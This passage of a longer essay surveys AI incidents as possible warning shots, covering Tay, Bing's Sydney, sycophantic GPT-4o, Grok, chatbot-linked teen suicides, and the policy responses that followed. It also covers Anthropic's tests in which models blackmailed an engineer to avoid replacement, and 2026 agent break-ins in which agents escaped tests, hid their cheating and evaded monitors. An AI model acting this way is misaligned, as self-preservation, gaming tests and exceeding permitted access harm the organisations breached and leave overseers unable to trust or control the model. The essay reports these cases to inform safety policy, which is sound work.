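Advice on spotting fakes does little to stop people doubting genuine recordings, and the general reminder in Clark and Lewandowsky's experiment made people doubt a true confession. A better defence is to give genuine recordings proof of where they came from. Some cameras now attach a digital signature when they take a picture, so anyone can check whether the file has changed since. But a missing signature proves nothing, because most real footage doesn't have one. Somebody who films a crime on an ordinary phone may still have to find other witnesses or a second recording before people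 believe the footage.

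## How misbehaviour of chatbots was read and acted on, 2016 to 2025

Deepfakes do harm because people deliberately misuse them, but chatbots have also misbehaved in ways that neither their developers nor many of their users wanted. These episodes are the closest most people have come to seeing a weak form of an AI system that its developer can't fully control.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that talked to people on Twitter and picked up phrases from them. Users soon got it to post racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it down within a day. The company apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), blamed a coordinated attack by some users, and promised to bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, staff accidentally put the bot back online days later while testing it, and it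 posted about drugs.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told Quartz that Tay was a prototype and the reaction had made the company think harder about quality assurance. ITPro's *Can Microsoft's new approach to AI erase the memory of Tay?* describes the internal ethics group and Office of Responsible AI that Microsoft later set up.

In February 2023, three days after Microsoft launched a version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology, the company's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, called Tay "one of the catalyzing events" for this work. *Microsoft is upstaging Google in A.I. now* (Mollman, 2023) reports him saying that the new technology had met less internal resistance than one might imagine because staff already knew how to prepare for a launch. By his account, then, Tay helped give Microsoft the confidence to launch a stronger chatbot, which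 ran into trouble within days.

### Sydney

In long conversations, Bing's chatbot called itself Sydney, an old internal code name. It told Kevin Roose of the New York Times that it loved him and that he was not happily married. It compared another reporter to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*.

Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes copied the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to 5 turns per conversation and 50 per day, according to Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions*. By 25 March it had raised the limits to 20 and 200, according to Pureinfotech's *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits* (2023).

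Scott told Roose that such problems would be "impossible to discover in the lab". But a user in India had described similar behaviour on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch. Mollman reported in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (2023) that a Microsoft chatbot named Sydney had told the user "you are irrelevant and doomed". Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, though Microsoft said it had been testing a predecessor of the chatbot in India since late 2020.

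Scott may have been right that only real users would expose the problem. At least one user apparently did so in a limited test, but the Microsoft representative who replied seemed not to understand what was happening. A small early release helps little if complaints don't reach anyone who can act on them.

Outsiders disagreed about what Sydney's behaviour meant. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared the chatbot to a comedian who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. Roose had asked Sydney to imagine its "shadow self", the hidden part of a personality, and to be as unfiltered as possible. Sydney responded by playing a chatbot that longed to be free. McGregor thought Sydney's hidden instructions, the earlier messages and the statistics of online text could explain every reply.

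This is probably a good account of where the words came from, but it isn't very reassuring about chatbots that can send emails or move money, because a threat that starts as improvisation can still do damage if the system can carry it out.

*Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, an online post from the same month, expressed much more worry. Its guess that Bing was running GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet announced, was correct. It also stressed how much money Microsoft could make by taking search business from Google.

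### Why one person's warning is another's bug

Gwern's *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* argues from this disagreement that a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation. Nothing terrible happens in a warning shot, so people who see a danger and those who see a minor bug can agree on all the facts. Whether they call it a warning depends on what they already believe about AI.

Gwern expects early warnings to be especially easy to dismiss because an incompetent attempt at manipulation is funny. Adults laugh when a small child threatens to kill them because nearly all children grow up to be moral, but nobody has a similar reason to trust that AI systems will. The developer patches the visible symptom, people make jokes and songs about the incident, and the next example seems like old news. People who promise to worry once there is a warning shot rarely say in advance what would count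 as one, so their promise doesn't commit them to much.

He also argues that Microsoft's repairs did not get rid of Sydney. Articles and screenshots about it became training data for other companies' models, and users have since reported similar personas, most strikingly in a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 that had not yet been trained to be a polite assistant. People chose which samples to share, so the samples don't show how common the behaviour is. A model that can imitate Sydney is also less worrying than one that turns hostile unprompted.

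The argument fits Tay and Sydney well, but it is harder to test on them because neither did much measurable harm. The harm was clearer in later cases.

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, and the model became excessively flattering, a fault researchers call sycophancy. It praised almost any idea and supported users' delusions, according to VentureBeat (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update.

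Hardly anyone called this a harmless quirk, so Gwern's pessimism seems too strong here. OpenAI was also fairly open about what had gone wrong. The update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The programmer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over those testers (Willison 2025).

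OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' feedback, which probably rewarded flattery. It later said that behaviour problems could now block a launch and that it would add an early testing phase, according to *OpenAI rolls back sycophantic GPT-4o update*. These promises went beyond fixing one product, but they bound only OpenAI, and outsiders could not check whether it kept them.

The withdrawal also restored an earlier version of GPT-4o, which had its own problems. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users missed the old model that the company brought it back for paying customers within days. When customers like an agreeable chatbot, the company has a reason not to fully correct its agreeableness.

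### Grok

In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. The company promised to publish these prompts and monitor Grok around the clock.

On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and removed the instructions it blamed. It said these had been active for 16 hours and had told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

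The May reforms did not prevent Grok's failure in July, but they made it easier to investigate, because outsiders could read a recent addition to the published prompt that encouraged politically incorrect claims. A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts. The US Department of Defense still announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million on 14 July, alongside similar awards to three competitors.

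Grok repeated Tay's failure on the same social network nine years later. Microsoft had also named copying a user's tone as one cause of Sydney's behaviour. xAI could have learned from both cases but was not required to. A few months later, Grok began editing photographs to undress people when users asked, and xAI again added limits only after an outcry.

### Young users

In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide. *It's going to take a catastrophic event for AI safety* (Cuthbertson, 2025) describes his prolonged interactions with a chatbot character before his death. That October his mother sued Character.AI, which ran the chatbot, and the company announced new safeguards for minors. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead.

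In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, sued OpenAI over his suicide, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. He had been using GPT-4o and died two weeks before the flattering update, so withdrawing the update could not have addressed whatever part the model played. OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Microsoft had noticed in 2023 that long conversations were a problem.

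The response extended well beyond one product. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September, and Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November. The Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies. In October California passed a law on companion chatbots, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for handling talk of suicide. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they should take a break and are not talking to a person. People harmed by a violation can sue. The governor vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed this one.

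Gwern would not call these deaths warning shots, because he uses that term for near misses and these were actual harm. They support his view that people respond much more to harm than to near misses. Under the inoculation argument, a limited harm that leads to new rules counts as a partial success, though that is a cold way to describe a child's death. The law came about 20 months after the first of these two deaths.

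Sydney alarmed people too, but it left no victims whose families could sue. Legislators also had experience with children's safety on social media, and having ideas ready makes it easier to act after any event that draws attention to a problem. The lawsuits did less to establish what had happened. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case and several others, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the death.

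The fourth condition, that the response also works against the strong form of the capability, looks doubtful. A reminder to take a break may help a lonely teenager, but it would not stop an AI system from deceiving its developer.

### Blackmail in company tests

The best-known evidence of such behaviour in 2025 came from companies' tests, not from public use. In May Anthropic described an experiment that placed its model Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company. The model read emails showing that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. It attempted blackmail in 84 percent of runs, even when the emails said its replacement shared its values. In June Anthropic reported results for 16 models from several developers. In one version of the scenario, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1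 in 80 percent.

Some observers discount these results because Anthropic had deliberately left the model few other ways to avoid replacement, and because the company knew of no similar case in real use. Blackmail is a natural next step in a story that mentions both a threat and a secret, so McGregor's comparison with improvisation applies here too. Researchers at AISI likened such work to that of researchers in the 1970s who claimed apes could use language, but who relied too heavily on striking anecdotes and used too few controls.

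One of Anthropic's comparisons makes pure play-acting a less convincing explanation. Claude used blackmail in 55.1 percent of runs where it wrote that the situation seemed real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was probably in a test. If it had been play-acting, it would presumably have used blackmail more often in the runs it described as tests. This doesn't settle the matter, because what a model writes about its situation may not reflect how it chose its action.

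California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI passed in 2025, treats test results differently from behaviour in use. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get round their controls if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to provoke it (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*). The exemption is reasonable, since developers might otherwise avoid looking for such behaviour, but it means the reporting rule does not cover the blackmail experiments.

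The same law partly answers Gwern. It defines in advance which incidents count and requires developers to report them within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. People can still argue about what "materially" means, but it is harder to decide afterwards that an event was only a bug. The EU's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm, so Sydney's threats alone would not have qualified under either law.

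### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, which McGregor started, collects reports of harm and near harm, mostly from the press. Cuthbertson reports that it recorded 253 incidents in 2024, more than in any previous year. One expert he interviewed thought AI was generally getting safer and that incidents were rising because more people were using it.

A count like this cannot show whether he was right, because some events are more likely to be recorded than others, a problem known as reporting bias. Suppose people have 100 million conversations with chatbots in one year, 10 in every million do harm, and journalists report 1 percent of the harmful ones. The database gains 10 incidents. If the number of conversations then triples, the rate of harm halves and journalists report 2 percent, the database gains 30 incidents, three times as many, even though each conversation is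 half as likely to do harm.

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tried to correct for such distortions by borrowing methods from the study of epidemics. It defines six phases, which run from no evidence of a harm, through rapid expansion, to the harm being rare and under control. A harm that continues at a steady level is called "endemic".

They first tested the method on self-driving cars, because companies testing them in California have to report every collision. The database's monthly counts had almost no relationship with the official ones (a correlation of 0.12). Phases calculated from the two sources matched in 15.3 percent of months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. The paper says the comparison covers 85 months, but its stated dates span only 74. Even on a generous reading, the database is a poor guide to trends.

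Reports about self-driving cars surged after fatal or serious accidents in 2016, 2018 and 2023, and fell back within 6 to 12 months after the first two. By contrast, after adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents jumped in March 2022 and did not return to their earlier level in the next 43 months. They link the jump to two face-swapping programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023, after the jump. They also measure how widely people use deepfake tools by how many programmers have bookmarked them on GitHub, which is a weak substitute for counting deepfakes. Their finding that deepfakes persisted is more believable than the date or cause they give for the jump.

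Abraham and colleagues attribute the contrast to who controls the technology. A few companies run self-driving cars under government permits, so regulators know which companies to contact. Nobody can recall deepfake software from the people who have copied it. Chatbots that run on a company's servers are more like the cars, and OpenAI could withdraw a bad update from everyone in days. A downloaded model is more like the deepfake software.

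The study does not cover chatbots, for which case reports are better evidence than any trend line. The reports show the same kinds of failure recurring in different products, but not how often. Sidhu and colleagues note that, unlike mature high-risk industries, AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses. They also cite research on AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3 percent of incidents, so a system that ignored complaints like the one from India would miss many incidents.

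Companies could publish rates, as OpenAI did in October 2025 when it estimated that 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's situation better or worse. But if every large developer published comparable figures every year, they would at least show whether such conversations were becoming more common among users or whether chatbots just had more users.

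## What followed the AI agent break-ins of 2026

In 2026, AI companies discovered that agents they were training or testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The known damage was small and AI's role in it was unusually clear, so these break-ins are the closest thing so far to a weak form of losing control of an AI system. They are a good test of whether people respond to such a warning, although most responses were still unfinished in early December.

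### The break-ins

The best-known target was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and code. In July, while OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, hundreds of them escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026), Chris Painter, the president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the break-in. The agents had found ways to cheat on the test and spent days trying to hide this. Painter described the attack as an offshoot of that effort.

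A less dramatic incident had happened three weeks earlier, on 19 June. An internal OpenAI agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending when it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved some non-public data, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

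Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta and Google disclosed cases too. In September OpenAI said it was also reviewing incidents on US government websites. In one, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026).

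| Incident | When it happened | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | 30 July |
| Australian Medicare portal | 19 June | 10 September, to the agency |
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 21 July |
| US government websites | Summer | 25 September |

Hugging Face detected the attack on its own and announced it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said that its agents were responsible. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had noticed nothing when OpenAI's email arrived 83 days after the incident. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but took another four weeks to send the email, which went to an address meant for tips from the public. The news then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

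OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Meeting the first of the five conditions, that the weak form is visible, therefore depended heavily on a developer searching its own records and admitting what it found.

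In both the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, the agents were running inside OpenAI, so the break-ins did not depend on a public release. This supports the argument in *Beware delaying public deployment* that keeping a model from the public does little about the dangers of internal use. But it also weakens the inoculation argument for releasing models, since society suffered its small losses without a release.

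### What the companies did

OpenAI first halted some training after the Hugging Face attack. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI seems to have begun a second, broader pause because of what it saw in its own systems, rather than because of bad publicity. The pause became public on 25 September, hours after the disclosure about government websites, but it had started earlier. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That puts the start on 20 September, when a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet.

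During the pause, OpenAI cut off internet access in training and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some agents reached the live internet by exploiting previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own setup. OpenAI said it had fixed these before restarting. It also said the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them.

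One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that a lot of web software relies on. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had corrected the mistake in February without knowing it was a security problem, and had not published a new version. They have now done so. The new version is probably the best example of the incidents leading to a defence that people outside the AI companies can use.

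It is harder to tell how much safer OpenAI's own systems have become. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported several more weaknesses from a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but neither group had verified this.

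Around the start of October, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of records for signs of misbehaviour, according to Information Age. In September it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This meant giving up some revenue, at least temporarily. AISI has since tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so work on stronger models continued.

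OpenAI also changed its position on regulation. On 9 September Lehane, its head of global affairs, called for mandatory national safety rules for the few companies at the frontier. He also endorsed four California bills, some of which OpenAI had previously declined to support. He attributed the change to the recent jump in capabilities, so the break-ins may have had little influence on it.

One of his proposals clearly did concern break-ins. He wrote that companies should have to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose systems their models enter without permission. OpenAI was asking for this duty on the same day that it told Services Australia about an incident it had known about for four weeks. Its email went out at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September in eastern Australia, when it was still 9 September in California. Kwon later said that the company had wanted to understand the facts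 before contacting anyone, but conceded that it would have been better to tell people early with partial information.

Employees at the companies added to the pressure by publishing an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, and a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could kill everyone within a decade. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI then all said they favoured a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The researcher was warning about where AI is heading, and could have held that view regardless of what happened at Hugging Face.

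### What Washington did

Two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the largest AI systems to keep a way to shut those systems down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records (Stan, 2026, *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*).

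The bill is a poor fit for the incident that inspired it. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents that occur outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The bill might therefore not have applied even to the weak form of the capability, while the fourth condition requires a response that works against the strong form. On 26 November the bill was still in committee, though Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January.

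A similar proposal also stalled in the Senate. On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked for unanimous consent to fast-track a bill requiring an emergency off switch. A single objection blocks such a request, and Rand Paul of Kentucky objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul proposed a committee to study the risks of superintelligence instead, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

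On 30 September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to appear, according to the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Several senators worried that restrictions would let China take the lead in AI. Ruben Gallego of Arizona doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let rogue agents operate unchecked. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

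Hawley's plan would make companies pay for damage done by agents they had designed recklessly, and make users liable for deploying agents recklessly. It would also let prosecutors charge a company that knew its agents could commit crimes and failed to build reasonable safeguards. MeriTalk reported that it was unclear when he would introduce the bill.

Liability for damage is a weak response to near misses, because there is little damage to pay for. If a break-in costs its victim $200,000 in repairs, a company worth hundreds of billions will hardly notice the bill, even if the same failure could have been disastrous elsewhere. The criminal part of Hawley's plan might do more, since it depends less on how much harm an agent happened to cause.

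The day before the hearing, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a safety accord. It covers internal controls and outside auditors but is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could choose to stop being morally bound. Trump had already told reporters that the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes".

In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which makes a federal law more likely but far from certain. Trump had threatened to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost (Giella, 2026, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*). If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so they would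 need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety. They intend it to quickly assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. It has no legal powers, but it could help legislators understand the next break-in sooner.

### What Australia did

On 24 September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI would face legal consequences (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI ‘will face legal consequences’ after hack, Australia’s PM says*). Legal consequences now look unlikely. The federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime, and the agent had apparently broken no current law (HeadTopics, *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*).

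On the same day as Albanese's remark, his department ordered a rapid review of the government's own arrangements. Under PM&C's *Terms of Reference*, the review had to assess whether existing offences, penalties and reporting duties were adequate. On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. The regulator would be able to penalise companies that refused independent checks of their models or failed to report cyber incidents quickly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

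Officials will also consider a "failure to prevent" offence, which a company would commit if its model caused harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove a guilty mind, which criminal law usually requires and which would be hard to find in an agent or in a developer who did not know what the agent was doing.

Albanese said that the direct effects of the breach were minor, but that a similar incident elsewhere might be more serious. Few politicians have come closer to stating the inoculation argument. So far, though, the government has mostly made promises. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the recommendations are for officials to consider a reporting requirement, and do not create one or set a start date. Parliament is not expected to pass the main legislation before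 2027.

In October a parliamentary committee went further and recommended that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report incidents to the government. OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome a legal duty to disclose breaches. They may well mean it, but they also had a good reason to seem cooperative. Both were waiting for Australia to approve large data centres whose computing power they had agreed to buy, according to LBC's *OpenAI and Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

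### Which responses the break-ins caused

Much of this might have happened without the break-ins. Before the July break-in, Illinois had already enacted a law requiring audits of frontier developers. In early 2025, California legislators had introduced at least two of the four state bills that OpenAI later endorsed, one on independent assessment and one on standards for AI auditors.

The same is true of the most detailed federal proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which would require audits and let the commerce secretary suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". Its sponsors introduced it after the Hugging Face attack, but they based it on a draft they had published in June. Its main obstacle, disagreement over state rules, also predates the attack. The original bill would stop states from adding certain requirements, while its Democratic co-author now wants to let them keep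 stricter rules.

Australia's Parliament set up its AI committee in August, weeks before anyone in government knew about the Medicare breach, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The government was also already developing national AI standards, though the breach probably changed what those standards will say about reporting and penalties.

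| Response | Already under way? | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | No | Ended on 1 October |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Apparently not | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, from a June draft | Being rewritten |
| Illinois audit law | Yes, already signed | Law |
| Australia's review of its AI arrangements | No | Recommendations accepted |
| Australia's AI standards | Yes | Not yet law |

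The evidence that the break-ins caused a response is strongest for the fast, narrow responses. OpenAI paused training within hours or days of an incident. The sponsors of the AI Kill Switch Act gave the Hugging Face attack as a reason for it, though they also cited the hacking abilities of two Anthropic models, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Most of the broader laws had earlier origins. Birkland's work on disasters would lead us to expect this pattern.

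It is also too early to count the unfinished bills as failures. Fewer than five months had passed since the Hugging Face attack, and even the unusually quick American response to thalidomide took more than twice as long.

### When one country should tell others

An agent running on a company's servers in one country can break into systems in another, so governments need a way to decide which incidents to tell each other about. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (2026), Gomez, Harré and colleagues propose eight criteria, applied in order. Officials first ask whether AI was a cause and whether the incident is exempt, for example because it involves military use. An incident then goes straight to international coordination, even if no one has been harmed, if it involves help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of a model's parameters or loss of the developer's control.

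For all other incidents, officials check whether the incident shares a cause with earlier ones and, if so, assess the group together. They also consider how severe the harm is, whether containing it requires other countries and whether it is irreversible. Finally, they consider whether a near miss reveals a fault that affects other systems or countries. They then label each incident "escalate", "alert" (share information) or "discard".

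Gomez and colleagues wrote these criteria before the July break-in, so it is a fair test of them. Under a literal reading, the Hugging Face attack should go straight to "escalate" because it involved a loss of the developer's control. But when they tried the criteria on ten other cases, they rated one in which an autonomous agent had acted against people's intentions only as "alert". The rating seems to depend on how much control a developer must lose, and officials in a hurry could easily disagree about that.

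The rule about shared causes would make more difference to the Medicare breach, in which an agent read some statistics and program files. The breach looks trivial on its own, but when considered with unauthorised activity affecting more than 100 organisations, it looks like a sign of a recurring fault in how a leading company contained its agents.

Current laws mostly would not require companies to report break-ins like those of 2026. Gomez and colleagues find that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 usually require a report only when an incident has caused actual harm. One of SB 53's thresholds is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in property damage, and none of the known break-ins came close to that. SB 53's rule on deceptive models might still cover the Hugging Face agents' attempts to hide their cheating, unless its exemption for certain tests applied.

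Governments would also need a channel for the reports. In September, Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to share information on AI dangers. That agreement could become such a channel if the two sides can agree on what counts as a danger.

### A warning, a promise or a security failure

People who think the warning worked can argue that the break-ins led to a lot of action while doing little damage. A leading company stopped training its best models twice and cancelled a release, Australia decided to create a regulator, and Brotli users got a fix for a flaw they had not known about.

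A less hopeful reading is that the companies and the White House responded to the warning with promises. The second pause lasted 11 days, and OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe enough to resume, before any outsiders had verified its repairs. By early December there was still no general federal duty to report dangerous AI behaviour, although almost everyone involved claimed to want one.

The break-ins can also be seen as ordinary security failures. Hugging Face's chief executive supported consequences for such attacks and mandatory public reporting but did not back the kill switch bill, according to The New York Sun's *Head of Company Hit by Rogue AI Model Backs Consequences for Attacks*. Some lawyers think existing law may be enough to hold a developer responsible. The nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology has sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law,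 asking a court to bar the company's agents from other people's systems. OpenAI says the case has no merit. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told the Senate hearing that negligence and product-liability law might apply too, though he would prefer a clearer statute.

The technical details partly support this view. Kwon said the Medicare breach was "not super-sophisticated". At the Senate hearing, Kurt Gaudette of the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in which an AI system rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Changing default passwords works as a defence whether the attacker is a criminal, a criminal using AI or an AI agent acting without human direction.

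Computer security does not usually have to deal with software that hides its actions from its owner. Fixing the flaw in the Medicare portal protects Medicare but does not stop the next agent from looking for a different flaw. The break-ins led to a quick and fairly sensible security response, but much less has been done to keep agents under control. The main safeguards are still the ones that OpenAI designed, and Hobbhahn told senators that researchers have no reliable way to monitor models whose reasoning people can no longer read.

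Companies were still training or testing the agents that broke into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so a law that applied only to released products would not have covered them. This makes it useful to check whether the bills now being rewritten cover models at that stage.

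## Whether repeated exposure dulls concern

Most of the bills that followed the AI break-ins will take months or years to pass, so their chances depend partly on whether people stay worried. Critics of the inoculation argument expect the worry to fade. They think people will get used to the risk after a long run of small AI incidents, leaving society less careful when the strong form arrives than if the weak form had never appeared.

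### Feelings, memories and rules

Habituation means reacting less strongly to a danger after repeated exposure to it without serious harm. Someone who hurries outside at the first fire alarm may not look up from their desk at the tenth, even though they know what the noise means.

A shifting baseline is a gradual change in what people regard as normal. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described it in 1995, arguing that each generation of researchers treated the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as the natural state and so underestimated how much had disappeared over a century. This could happen even if they cared about lost fish as much as their predecessors did.

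In the normalisation of deviance, deviant behaviour becomes an organisation's norm when people repeat it without a catastrophe, according to Lit Hub's summary of the sociologist Diane Vaughan's argument. Vaughan developed the idea in her study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. On earlier flights, hot gas had damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, although the design did not allow for such damage. The shuttle kept returning safely, and engineers and managers came to treat some damage as an acceptable risk.

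The deaths of seven astronauts in the 1986 Challenger accident did not stop NASA from making a similar mistake with a different part, the foam that broke off the shuttle's fuel tank during launches. In 2003 a piece of it fatally damaged the shuttle Columbia. According to BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies*, investigators largely blamed NASA's safety climate for its failure to see earlier foam losses as near misses, and found that NASA had put cost and schedule ahead of safety.

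These mechanisms call for different remedies. Historical records can correct a shifting baseline but won't help much against habituation, since a habituated person may already know the history. An auditor who compares an organisation's practice with its original rules can catch normalised deviance, if the organisation hasn't rewritten them.

### Judging a lucky escape

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to success, failure or a near miss in which luck prevented failure. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, but their ratings of the manager who failed differed significantly from both. In further experiments, people who knew about a near miss then chose riskier options.

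*Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) found the same tendency in decisions about natural disasters. People who had escaped flood damage by chance chose less insurance than people without that experience, and some chose none. People who had escaped a hurricane by chance were less willing to evacuate from the next one. According to Newswise, experts in risk and natural disasters behaved like the general public, so there is little reason to assume AI researchers would react differently.

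A near miss can dull or heighten concern, depending on how people interpret it. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and offshore oil drilling. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first kind "resilient" near misses and the second "vulnerable" near misses.

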